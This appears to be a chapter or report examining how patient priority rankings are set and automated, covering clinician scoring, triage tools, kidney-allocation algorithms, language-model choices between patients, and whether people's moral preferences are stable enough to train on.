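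Clinicians and researchers in Queensland designed a priority score to make these judgments explicit. For each of ten types of operation, the clinicians listed the factors they already took into account. Software then showed them pairs of imaginary patients, each worse off on a different factor, and asked which patient was more urgent. It calculated the weights from their answers. In the simplest score of this type, a patient's priority P grows with the number of days they have waited, t:

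P = α × t.

The urgency coefficient, α, is higher for patients in greater need. Suppose it is 3 for a patient with a very painful hernia and 1 for a patient with a mild one. The first patient reaches 90 points after 30 days, and the second after 90 days. The patient in severe pain therefore ranks higher only after waiting more than a third as long as the patient with the mild hernia. A score that ignored waiting time could leave the patient with the mild hernia at the bottom of the list indefinitely.

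Clinicians agree in advance on the weight of each factor, and later supply only facts about their own patients. When they assess a patient, they mark how severe each factor is without seeing the weights, which makes it harder to deliberately push a patient up the list. The form also has room for matters that are hard to quantify, such as whether the patient can care for themselves or others.

The weights still combine medical knowledge with values. Surgeons know better than most people how likely a hernia is to become dangerous, but they aren't trained to decide whether severe pain should count for more than being unable to work. The designers compared the score with the three categories in a simulation using past patients, so we don't yet know how clinicians would behave once a patient's operation depended on the form.

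### Supplying facts that the model lacks

A ranking can use only the facts that someone has recorded. In *Health care professionals' perceptions of machine learning based clinical decision support systems*, Webb, Thavanesan and colleagues surveyed 60 clinicians in the United Kingdom and Ireland who help choose treatments for cancer of the oesophagus, the tube between the throat and the stomach. They compared the answers with a model trained on decisions about 893 patients at a Southampton hospital. The model predicts which treatment a team will choose and does not rank patients, but a ranking could easily omit the facts this model omits.

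Twenty-two respondents named factors outside the model, including difficulty swallowing, weight loss, exercise tests and family support. Some mentioned side effects such as nerve damage, which would matter more to a violinist than to most people. A hospital could add many of these facts to the model's input, and an audit for extra clinical knowledge could show whether it needs to. Others may be harder to record. One specialist nurse warned that you have to meet patients, because they often differ from how they appear on paper.

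The patient's preference was important to 88% of respondents, but only 69% said their teams routinely discussed it. The model doesn't include it because teams often meet before anyone has found out what the patient wants. Webb and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of treatment decisions differ from the clinicians' recommendation because of patient preference. In these cases, the clinician contributes by passing on what only the patient knows.

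The comparison also revealed influences that clinicians might not endorse. Age was the third most important factor in the model but ninth in the clinicians' ranking. No respondent put gender in their top ten, yet it affected the model's predictions more than any single additional illness did. Because the model learned from real decisions, teams may be giving age and gender more weight than they realise. Age may also be a proxy for physical fitness, which the records measure poorly. In either case, a ranking trained on past decisions would continue to reflect these influences, even though no one had decided that it should.

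Nearly all respondents considered dementia important, but it had almost no influence on the model. Only 1.1% of the patients, about ten people, had it. Webb and colleagues measured importance by shuffling one factor among the patients and checking how much worse the predictions became, so a rare condition scores low even if it is decisive for those who have it. A clinician's judgment is probably most valuable for such patients. Few clinicians answered the survey, with a response rate of about 6–8%, and many respondents dropped out before the later questions.

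### Overriding an emergency triage tool

A triage nurse in an American emergency department gives each patient an urgency level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that recommends this level. The tool uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems to estimate the chances of critical illness (death in hospital or a stay in intensive care), emergency surgery and admission. If the chance of critical illness or surgery exceeds a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation with an explanation and can choose a different level.

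The tool's probabilities are forecasts, but setting its thresholds requires a value judgment about how much delay is acceptable for other patients. Suppose level 2 began at a 5% chance of critical illness. Of 20 patients exactly at that threshold, about one would become critically ill, but staff would hurry all 20 into treatment and less urgent patients would wait longer.

Andrew Taylor and colleagues studied the tool at three emergency departments, comparing the 180 days before each introduced it with the 180 days after. Levin and colleagues report that the share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. Hospitals can often treat low-urgency patients in a separate fast track. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292, or by about 16 minutes after adjustment for other changes. The departments also handled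 9.6% more visits.

Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), an article about the original study, reports that critically ill patients were moved to critical care over two hours sooner and that nurses using the tool identified more of them at triage. These improvements are substantial, but the study had no randomised comparison group, so the tool may not have caused them. The study also did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it can't show whether their health improved. Some of the follow-up's authors work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer.

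Nurses who usually agreed with the tool generally did better than the tool alone, while those who often disagreed did worse than it. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage that Jikguard quotes, that the nurses who agreed may have been more skilled and better at recognising when the tool was right. The results therefore do not establish that nurses should follow the tool more often. A fairer test would look only at patients for whom the nurse and the tool chose different levels, and check which level better matched each patient's outcome.

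Overriding a ranking also differs from overriding a diagnosis because it affects other patients. If a nurse moves the tenth person in a queue to the front, nine people wait longer. The nurse may have good reasons for the change but know little about those nine.

### Turning public choices into kidney priorities

Kidney allocation has become the main test of whether researchers can build people's values into an algorithm. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) examines kidney exchanges, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several sets may produce the same number, and something then has to break the tie.

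For example, one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two others have type B and donors with type A. Only one of the two can swap with the first patient. The standard algorithm's choice between them depends on technical details of the software.

To find a better way of choosing, Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 online participants which facts about patients a policy should consider. Age came up 80 times, although the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Health problems linked to behaviour came up 53 times, other health problems 44 times, and dependents 18 times. Most participants did not find race an acceptable consideration.

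Another 289 people then chose between fictional patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These options produce eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs, and each participant judged every pair. The researchers summarised the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each type of patient a score, s. The probability that a participant chooses type i over type j is

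s_i / (s_i + s_j).

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank received a score of 1, and the same patient with cancer in remission received 0.236. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the healthy patient 81% of the time (1/1.236).

The scores measure how consistently people choose one patient over another, not how strongly they feel about it, so they don't show that saving the healthy patient is four times as important. If everyone slightly preferred to save the healthy patient, everyone would choose that patient, and the gap between the scores would be enormous. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties between sets with the same number of transplants, and never to save one favoured patient instead of two others.

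In 20 simulated runs of five years each, the algorithm matched about 62% of patients whether or not it used scores based on people's values to break ties. Every type of patient had about the same chance of a match without the scores, but with them the most favoured type was matched nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those where the patient has blood type O and can accept only a type O kidney. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order made little difference.

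Participants' choices in the survey also reflected both their values and their beliefs about facts. They favoured a 30-year-old light drinker with cancer in remission over a heavy drinker of the same age with no other illness. They may have blamed the heavy drinker for needing a kidney, or they may have expected a transplant to help a heavy drinker less. A doctor could correct that expectation if it were wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that whoever sets the priorities should have expert advice, for instance on the outlook for skin cancer in remission. Giving participants a forecast of each patient's benefit would go further, because drinking could then affect their choices mainly through their values.

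### What simple scores leave out

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they would choose between kidney patients. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. For example, someone might think that age shouldn't matter below 60 but should matter a lot above it. They would treat a 30-year-old and a 50-year-old the same, but a score that deducts the same number of points for every year of age would rank the 30-year-old higher.

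Participants also disagreed about which facts were relevant. If half the public thinks dependents should count and half thinks they should not, an average gives dependents a moderate weight that nobody supports. Keswani and colleagues conclude that each person needs an individual model. Freedman and colleagues mention that such models could be combined by having them vote on each decision. Voting avoids averaging the weights, but the majority still overrules the minority.

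Six of the 20 participants were unsure of some of their judgments, and four changed their minds during the interview, so stated preferences may not last. Thirteen thought AI could be useful for allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight. The sample is too small to estimate public opinion, but it does show that some people reason in ways that the usual models can't represent, however many answers they are trained on.

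### How language models choose between patients

A language model can in principle follow more complicated reasoning than a weighted sum. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models from 2024 and 2025 with people who had faced the same choices. The table shows how often people and two of the models chose each type of patient from Freedman and colleagues' survey.

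| Patient | People | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, healthy | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 77% | 81% | 74% |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 63% | 72% | 57% |
| 70, rarely drank, healthy | 56% | 47% | 72% |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 44% | 53% | 29% |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 36% | 31% | 43% |
| 70, drank heavily, healthy | 24% | 16% | 22% |
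| 70, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 6% | 0% | 1% |

People and models agreed on the top two and bottom two patient types but combined the facts differently when ranking the others. People generally favoured younger patients, but they ranked a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank above a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer. DeepSeek-R1 ranked all four younger types above all four older ones. GPT-4o gave more weight to drinking than to age.

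In a separate set of scenarios, models nearly always agreed with people when one patient was better off in every respect. In controversial cases, most models often chose the patient that most people had not. They gave more weight to the expected years of life gained, while people gave more to time spent waiting. In the example of Maria and Tom, the models behaved as if w were lower. Some choices also depended on irrelevant details, such as the order in which the patients were described. Reversing the order changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice in 5 of 14 scenarios, all of which involved patients with different numbers of dependents. It never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice. All of these models are now old, so current models may have different preferences.

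#### Consistency and disagreement

Across the 14 scenarios, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority. Dickerson and colleagues asked each model the same questions 60 times, and only 0.2–6.2% of its answers went against its usual choice. They argue that a model that nearly always gives the same answer hides reasonable disagreement.

The comparison is between many people and one model asked repeatedly, and one person asked 60 times might be just as consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that hospitals would probably use a single model for many decisions, so its answers should reflect the range of opinion. But a model that copies that range agrees with individual people less often. If people split 83% to 17% on every scenario, a model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 83% of the time. A model that varies its answers in the same proportions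 agrees only 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of the time, and it also treats identical patients differently. It seems better to decide consistently and report how divided people are. Dickerson and colleagues recommend showing several plausible options with their frequencies.

#### When neither patient has a better claim

Individual people can also be undecided. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) examined this using choices between kidney patients who differed in age, drinking and dependents. When Dickerson and colleagues let people and models flip a coin, people did so fairly often across all the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Changing the option to "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

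The low rate of coin flips in the kidney experiment appears to conflict with the results of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose models escalated most dilemmas about self-driving cars. However, the two studies used different models and gave them different options. In the kidney experiment, a model could flip a coin, which still settles the matter, but it could not leave the decision to a person. A low rate of coin flips is therefore weak evidence about whether a model would hand over a moral decision.

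Dickerson and colleagues also tried to train models to choose as people do. They used data from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs, taking 30 answers per person for training and 10 for testing. Without a coin-flip option, training raised the accuracy of the best language model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58.0% to 76.7%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 77.6%, so the language model's broader abilities brought no advantage. Neither was likely to come close to 100%, because people disagreed and the input didn't identify whose judgment to predict.

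With the coin-flip option, Qwen-3-14B improved from 45.2% to 65.8%. The trained models now flipped coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. A system that used these flips to decide when to hand over moral decisions would send people many cases they found easy and keep most of those they found hard.

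### Who should set the priorities?

Clinicians have a strong claim to make the forecasts wherever a model doesn't do better, but a weaker claim to set the weights. Freedman and colleagues doubt that medical training especially helps someone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children. Some doctors seem to agree. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which kidney specialists focused on patients' health and preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers.

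Patients bear the consequences of the ranking, and each can decide whether to accept a treatment. But they can't each decide their own place in the queue, because they are competing with one another. They also don't agree as a group. In studies in the United Kingdom and Australia, kidney patients considered both medical facts and age relevant but differed on how to balance total benefit against equal access.

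The public has a claim to a say in how patients are ranked because anyone may need a kidney, and in many countries taxpayers fund the health service. The usual objection is that the public may be prejudiced. Freedman and colleagues addressed this by using only facts about patients that more participants accepted than rejected as grounds for ranking, though they warn that subtler bias can remain. Their online participants also may not have been representative. Another study, which Keswani and colleagues cite, found that ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs, so it matters who is asked.

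A fixed rule also depends on the judgment of the people who write it. In many kidney exchanges, a committee sets the weights, and Freedman and colleagues describe the process as often opaque and improvised. They want patients, donors, surgeons, other hospital staff and policymakers to take part. That would make the process fairer, but they don't specify how to structure it, and the participants would still need a way to settle their disagreements.

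#### Reasons to automate a moral decision

Freedman and colleagues, including the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who worked on both the kidney algorithm and the interviews, give three reasons for leaving some moral decisions to computers. A self-driving car may have to act before anyone can be consulted. A single online advertisement may be too trivial to justify a person's time, even if millions of them together matter morally. And in a kidney exchange, the moral choice is part of a search through more combinations of swaps than a person could examine.

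The computation required is a convincing reason for software to find the swaps, but not for it to choose the values, because people can set the weights before the search begins. They can also simulate the likely effects and revise the weights if they object to the results. People then still exercise judgment, but over the rule rather than each patient.

#### Owning a decision about one patient

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, doctors at the University of Virginia and Harvard, defend a larger role for clinicians, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that there is no single correct treatment, because choosing one means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Guidelines come from trials whose participants may differ from the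 patient in their other illnesses, circumstances or goals. Departing from a guideline can therefore be good medicine, but someone has to be accountable for that decision. Parsons and Rodman think an AI can't be accountable because it has nothing to lose.

They add that a doctor is truly accountable for a decision only if the doctor still reasons about it and has a stake in the result. By that standard, a clinician who approves an AI's plan without thinking about it isn't truly accountable, even if their name is on the decision.

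This is a good argument about treating one patient, but it doesn't extend easily to ranking several. A doctor who will see the same patient again has a reason to do their best for that patient and little reason to consider a stranger further down the list. The predictable result is category creeping, in which doctors move their own patients into higher-priority categories. The doctor answers to the patient who moves up, but those who move down may never find out why they waited longer.

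#### Consistent rules and individual discretion

A ranking rule gives the same priority to patients with the same recorded facts, whoever their doctor is. A hospital can publish the rule, and patients can challenge its weights before those weights affect their own place in the ranking. Researchers can also test it for unequal effects, which is difficult when the reasons exist only in a clinician's mind. But no list of criteria covers everything, and rigidly applying an incomplete one can itself be unfair.

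Whether a patient's ranking should change depends on the surgeon's reason for requesting an exception. If a surgeon reports that a patient has suddenly lost a lot of weight, the surgeon is correcting a forecast, and the ranking should change. If the surgeon thinks a patient should come first because the patient cares for a disabled child, the same reason applies to every carer on the list. Moving only this patient would be unfair to carers whose doctors didn't ask. The surgeon should instead propose changing the weights used to rank everyone.

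Hospitals could therefore give clinicians wide discretion over facts and much less over values. Clinicians would need to record the reason for every override, and a reason that kept recurring would suggest that the criteria were incomplete. Webb and colleagues recommend recording overrides so that developers can train on them later. That is sensible for corrections to forecasts, but training on overrides of value judgments would let the most insistent clinicians gradually change the priorities without anyone else's agreement.

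Some patients will still be tied after everyone has agreed on the facts and on how much weight to give each factor. If a clinician then chooses between two tied patients, someone is accountable for the decision, but the clinician has no better basis for choosing than the system does. A lottery would at least give both patients the same chance.

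## Do people's preferences stay the same long enough to train on?

To build a ranking rule that reflects people's values, researchers usually ask participants to choose between pairs of fictional patients in a single sitting. A hospital could then apply the rule for years, which makes sense only if the participants would still give much the same answers. When researchers have repeated the questions, people have nearly always given the same answers in clear cases but have often changed them in close ones.

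### From choices to weights

Freedman and colleagues gave each type of kidney patient a single score. That becomes impractical when patients differ in many ways, so later studies use a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a weight for each fact. For one participant choosing between patients A and B, the model is

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β₁ × (A₁ − B₁) + β₂ × (A₂ − B₂) + …

P(A) is the probability that the participant chooses A. A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values for one fact, such as years of life gained, and β₁ is its weight. If the right-hand side is the score gap, then

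P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score gap)).

A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

In the earlier example, Maria has 10 years of life to gain and one year of waiting, while Tom has six years to gain and four of waiting. With weights of 0.15 per year of life and 0.2 per year of waiting, both score 1.7, so the model predicts that the participant will choose each of them half the time. The ratio of the weights, 0.2/0.15 = 4/3, is the value of w at which they tied before.

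Like Freedman and colleagues' scores, the weights also reflect how consistently people choose. Doubling both weights would leave every ranking unchanged but move every probability further from 50%. Someone who often contradicts themselves therefore gets small weights. One session can reveal this inconsistency, but not whether the weights will be the same next month.

### The same choice on different days

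Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, invited online participants to up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices between two kidney patients. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with their presentation shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The researchers ran two studies with different facts about the patients, and analysed responses from the 19 and 52 participants, respectively, who answered at least 300 questions.

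Response instability is the share of a participant's answers to a repeated choice that differ from their most common answer, so it can't exceed 50%. It averaged 1% or less on uncontroversial choices, where nearly everyone agreed. On controversial choices, it averaged 10–18% according to the paper's summary, although the four in the detailed results range only from 10% to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study never changed their answer to any repeated choice.

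These percentages understate how often a person's answers would differ between two sessions. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time and varies at random, their answers on two occasions will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with up to five sessions, about two days apart. Participants chose between patients who differed in eight ways, including years on the waiting list, child dependents and past violent crimes. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Average instability on the six repeated choices ranged from 6% to 20%, and was lower when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. Those who dropped out may have been less consistent, so the figures could be too low for the public as a whole.

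Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants spent longer on answers that went against their usual choice, on average 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 to 10. They could correct a choice before confirming it, but did so less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, since one pair differed in five ways and participants still gave the same answer 99% of the time. The gap between the patients' scores was a better predictor. The closer the two patients' scores were for a participant, the more often that participant changed their answer, and Keswani and colleagues found the same pattern.

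People's answers are least stable on close choices, which is a problem for training because those choices are also the most informative. If someone prefers a patient who would gain 20 more years of life to one who has waited a year longer, that reveals little about how they trade life-years against waiting time. A choice they find difficult shows roughly where the two balance. A deferral system would also hand these unstable cases to people, because the model's confidence is low when the options' scores are close.

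### When the weights change

A person's answers can vary even if their weights stay the same, for example when they are nearly indifferent between two patients. To look for changes in the weights, both research teams trained a separate model on each of a person's sessions and compared the models' predictions for many new pairs of patients. Model instability is how much those predictions differ.

In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. The gap is small, but the comparison is uneven because the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions and so had much more data. Two session models of the same person can also disagree simply because each learned from only 60 answers, and to different questions. To measure this effect, the researchers trained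 session models on answers generated by a fixed rule. These models agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, so more than half of the disagreement between one person's sessions might have occurred even if the person had been perfectly consistent.

Keswani and colleagues corrected for agreement that would occur by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two session models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, model stability is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The correlation between model stability and the time between sessions was −0.12, meaning that models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. Keswani and colleagues incorrectly describe the correlation as positive. It is too weak to predict how much any one person will change.

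They then divided the participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups.

| Repeated answers | Session models | Participants | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began with more complicated weights |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many facts, with little change in the weights |
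| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most facts and shifted weight among them |

A split at the median labels about half the participants unstable on each measure, however consistent people are in general, so the table doesn't show that 153 of 404 people have unstable values in any absolute sense. The shifts in the last group's weights had a correlation of 0.74 with the session number, but this is less dramatic than it looks because the measure adds each session's change to the previous total and so can never fall.

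### How much worse do predictions get?

Keswani and colleagues trained several models to predict participants' choices. A neural-network version of the Bradley-Terry model, trained separately for each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a small language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors in all four groups.

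Some of this gap is unavoidable. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, a model that has learned their values perfectly will still mispredict 20% of their answers. A high error rate therefore doesn't show that a person's values have changed.

A better test is to train on one session and see whether predictions get worse over the later ones. For the least stable group, error grew significantly with the number of questions since training when the model had learned from session 1, 3 or 4, and the increase after session 2 narrowly missed significance. By a rough calculation from the published regression, the error rate rose by between one and four percentage points from the first later questions to the last, so most of the errors for these people were present from the start. But the average person who completed the study did so in little more than a week. Preferences could change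 much more over several years, when people may fall ill or care for a sick relative.

Telling the model how consistent each participant has been might improve its predictions. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues tried this in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), using data from the same kidney survey as Boerstler and colleagues. Across three types of model and two datasets, accuracy rose in four of the six tests, by at most 0.2 percentage points, and fell in two, by at most 0.7. These changes are too small to matter in practice, and knowing that someone often changes their mind doesn't show which answer they will give next. Sheraz and colleagues still see potential in the approach.

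Combining many people's answers should cancel out some of the random changes, but it helps less when opinion is almost evenly divided. In one choice studied by Boerstler and colleagues, 52.9% of all answers favoured the same patient, while the average participant departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time. With only 52 people, a second survey could easily produce the opposite majority. Combining answers also can't correct for a change that most people share.

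### Do clinicians change their answers too?

The participants in both kidney studies were members of the public deciding about hypothetical patients. Clinicians might be more consistent because they make similar decisions every week, but Fahed, Darsaut and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology* that few studies give clinicians the same cases twice. Consistency is also hard to measure from ordinary medical records. Benani, Meneton and colleagues (2026) report in *How to measure intra-physician variability in clinical decision-making?* that there is no known validated method for measuring how often one physician decides differently about comparable patients.

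The available results suggest that clinicians often change their answers too. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which American surgeons judged the same 19 cases twice, some time apart. In eight cases, 20–29% of the answers changed, and in another four, at least 30% did. Fewer than 10% changed in only two cases. Fahed and colleagues report similar results for specialists deciding whether to remove a blood clot from a stroke patient's brain. In 7 of 41 cases, at least a quarter of the specialists reversed their decision.

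Experience may not make people much more consistent. *A computed tomography based survey study* tested whether doctors made the same decision about operating on pelvic fractures when asked again. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, experienced doctors scored 0.58 and inexperienced ones 0.51, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A structured tool doesn't guarantee consistency either. In *Preliminary accuracy, inter- and intra-rater reliability*, five people used a scoring tool to decide whether to refer patients with a possible tear in a neck artery. They agreed with their own earlier decisions 75% to 98% of the time.

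Emergency triage is the repeated decision closest to ranking patients. *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana* found that medical students and junior doctors gave a case the same urgency category 74% of the time and were within one category 97% of the time. A one-category difference can determine who sees a doctor first.

These studies don't show that clinicians' values are unstable, because a surgeon who reverses a decision may have changed their forecast of how the operation will go. Fahed and colleagues take such reversals as a sign that nobody knows which treatment works better. The kidney surveys specified how many years each patient would gain, so a changed answer is more likely to involve a change in values. None of the clinical studies had doctors choose repeatedly between patients competing for the same treatment.

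Having a personal stake doesn't seem to make people much more consistent. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* asked patients and members of the public whether they would rather be dead or live in the worst possible state of health, then asked again later. About 82% of the patients and 84% of the public gave the same answer, so around one person in six changed their mind about a choice that depends almost entirely on values.

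Designers of priority scores don't always check for such changes. Allepuz, Espallargues and colleagues (2008), in *Prioritisation of patients on waiting lists for hip and knee arthroplasties*, evaluated Spanish scores for joint replacement and cataract surgery. The weights came from patients, relatives, health workers and the public, who had ranked descriptions of patients. The evaluation measured whether different doctors gave the same patient similar scores, and agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It did not examine whether a doctor would give the same patient the same score again, or whether the people behind the weights would still rank patients the same way.

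### Why a deferral rule may not notice

Suppose a system chooses between two patients for someone if it can predict that person's choice with at least 80% confidence, and otherwise asks the person. It has learned the weights from the earlier example, 0.15 per year of life gained and 0.2 per year waited. Patient A would gain 20 more years of life than patient B, who has waited five years longer. The score gap is 0.15 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 2, so the system predicts with 88% confidence that the person would choose A, and it doesn't ask.

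Since the survey, the person has met patients who spent years waiting for a kidney, and the person's weight on waiting has risen to 0.7. The gap is now 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the person would choose B 62% of the time. The system still chooses A because it predicts that the person would choose A 88% of the time, which fit their old answers, but the true figure is now 38%.

If the person's survey answers had instead been randomly inconsistent, the model would have learned smaller weights. With both weights halved, the gap would be 1 and the probability 73%, so the system would ask the person.

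| The person | Weight on a life-year | Weight on a year waited | True chance of choosing A | System's estimate | Does it ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not changed | 0.15 | 0.2 | 88% | 88% | No |
| Was erratic during the survey | 0.075 | 0.1 | 73% | 73% | Yes |
| Changed after the survey | 0.15 | 0.7 | 38% | 88% | No |

The system's confidence reflects inconsistency in the training data but not later changes in preference. Asking an erratic person also helps less than it seems to, because they may give an unusual answer that day. If the aim is to follow their usual preference, q could be about 86% on a close choice, rather than nearly 100%.

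When people's preferences change, the correct answers change too. Research on experts whose accuracy changes doesn't cover this problem. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), for example, assumes that the relationship between cases and correct answers stays fixed while the expert gets better or worse.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, though it used language models to simulate the users. Its agents fetched household items or chose products for users. They kept notes on each user's preferences and could ask a question when a request was unclear. Partway through, the researchers gave each user new preferences, let the agents work with the users for a while, then tested the agents on further tasks.

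One version of the agent could ask questions before acting but received no corrections afterwards. Once it had notes about a user, it no longer treated requests as unclear, so it rarely asked, even though many of the notes were now wrong. In the final household test, it completed 35.7% of the tasks, compared with 44.8% for an agent that kept no notes. An agent that could ask and also received corrections after its mistakes completed 68.8%. The agent that could only ask did better in shopping, where it completed 56.0% of the tasks, compared with 27.0% for the agent without notes and 70.3% for the one that also received corrections.

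Liang and colleagues also proved a general version of this result. If every request seems clear to an agent and it never learns of its mistakes, its expected number of errors after a preference changes can grow in proportion to the number of tasks. The agent cannot detect the change because nothing it observes before acting looks different.

These experiments show how a deferral rule can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. The simulated users' preferences changed suddenly and concerned things like drinks and cameras. Keswani and colleagues studied real people making moral choices, but measured how well models predicted those choices and did not test a system that decides when to ask. No published study seems to have tested such a system with real people making moral choices.

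### Which changes should count?

A system that detects a change in someone's preferences still has to determine which answers to follow. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or inattention. An ideal system would adopt only the legitimate changes.

Fatigue and learning can change a person's choices in the same way. Suppose a participant starts by considering life-years, waiting time and dependents, but by the fifth session considers only life-years. They may have grown tired and started reading only one line of each description, in which case their early answers better reflect their values. Or they may have worked out through practice what matters most to them, in which case their later answers do. A developer would need to know which explanation is right to choose the training data, but the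 participant's 300 answers fit both. Participants in the two groups with stable answers did come to consider fewer factors, and Keswani and colleagues could not establish why.

People whose answers are unstable are just as hard to interpret. They may not have formed a view yet, or they may weigh so many facts that small differences in emphasis change their answer. Boerstler and colleagues add that some may be indifferent between two patients and choose a different one each time, even though their values haven't changed.

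Response times give conflicting evidence. Participants tended to be less stable when they took longer, which suggests they found the decisions hard, but the group that was unstable on both measures answered faster than the group that was unstable only in its answers. Participants' own accounts help only partly. Keswani and colleagues asked those who finished all five sessions how much each fact had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers tended to name more facts than their choices reflected, so they may not have known exactly how they were deciding.

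Knowing why a preference changed would settle some cases. The system should follow the new answer if someone gives more weight to waiting because they have learned what years of dialysis are like, but not if they did so on a single evening when they were tired. Other cases would remain disputed even then. A doctor who has worked through a long shortage may stop being troubled by long waits, and colleagues could reasonably disagree about whether that doctor has become more realistic or merely got used to the waits.

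No simple rule based on when people answered avoids this judgment. A system that always follows the latest answers treats fatigue as insight, and one that always follows the first answers ignores anything people have learned since. Averaging the old and new weights on waiting in the example gives 0.45, a value the person may never have held. The system would then favour A with 68% confidence. A is still the wrong choice given the person's current preferences, but the confidence is low enough that the system would ask them.

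## How can a system keep up when people change?

A deferral system can go out of date in two ways. A radiologist may read X-rays less accurately at noon than at 8 a.m., although the correct diagnoses haven't changed. Or the people whose values determine a ranking may come to think that waiting time should count for more, which changes the correct ranking. Researchers have tested several methods for the first problem, but these don't solve the second and can make it worse.

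### When an expert's accuracy drifts

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study in which 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms at workshops. Their specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. At those rates, false alarms per 1,000 healthy women would rise from about 173 to 283.

The usual deferral rule compares p, the model's chance of being right, with a single q for the person. Under drift, q depends on the time t, and the system should defer when

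q_t ≥ p.

Tracking the drift helps only if the person's accuracy, q_t, crosses the model's, p. Suppose a radiologist's accuracy on some set of X-rays falls from 88% to 76% over a morning. If the model is right on 80% of them, the system should defer to the radiologist early in the morning and let the model decide later. If the model is right on only 70%, the system should defer all morning, whether or not it tracks the decline.

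The researchers built two versions of a rule that can follow such changes. The first learns a separate "defer" score for each position in a working session. The second uses a recurrent neural network, which processes cases in order and carries forward a summary of earlier ones. At each step, it receives the new case and whether the expert was right the last time the system deferred. The table compares both versions with a standard system that ignores time. The first six rows show accuracy in percent, and the last two show the probability that the system ranks an X-ray with a finding above one without it.

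| Task and simulated expert | Ignores time | Score for each step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, sharp decline late in the session | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| Photographs, temporary lapse | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| Photographs, milder changes | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| Hate speech, steady decline | 90.7 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Hate speech, warm-up and then fatigue | 91.1 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
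| Hate speech, improvement with practice | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Chest X-rays, general radiology | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
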